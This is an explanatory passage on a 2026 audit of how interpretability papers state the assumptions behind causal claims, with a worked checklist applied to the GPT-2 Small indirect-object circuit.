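In *Position*, a May 2026 paper on disclosing assumptions, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu examined how papers justify basing causal claims on scores. Two people coded 30 interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated statement of identification assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 to 26 of the papers treated a validation score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify doing so.

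The figure of zero out of 30 is less informative than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and few authors would put a section on assumptions in an abstract. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa was 0.26).

A smaller audit that did cover the main text is better evidence. None of its ten papers had a dedicated section either, though six discussed their assumptions in part. One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the result can't show how common the problem is across the field.

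They recommend that every causal claim come with five pieces of information. Here they are for the claim that 26 attention heads are how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, using evidence from earlier sections:

1. **Is the claim causal?** Yes. It says that these heads produce the model's preference for the right name, not just that their activations predict it.
2. **What is the basis for it?** Path patching and mean ablation, on sentences from a fixed set of templates. Following Asiaee, the researchers should also give an interval for the score and say how many circuits they compared.
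3. **What has to be true?** No important route lies outside the 26 heads and the MLP blocks left intact. The replacement activations do not open routes that are normally dormant. The logit difference between the two names captures the behaviour.
4. **Which assumption has someone tested?** The first, and it failed. The completeness test described earlier found large gaps between the circuit and the full model.
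5. **What changes if an assumption fails?** The claim becomes narrower. These heads can produce most of the preference when average values replace the other heads, but other parts of the model also contribute, and a different replacement might favour a different circuit.

The original IOI researchers ran the test in item 4 and reported the result, so a paper can meet much of this standard without a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. The list also needs an item for claims about a component's causal role, such as calling a head a name mover. By Hu and colleagues' standard, such a claim needs its own falsifiable prediction.
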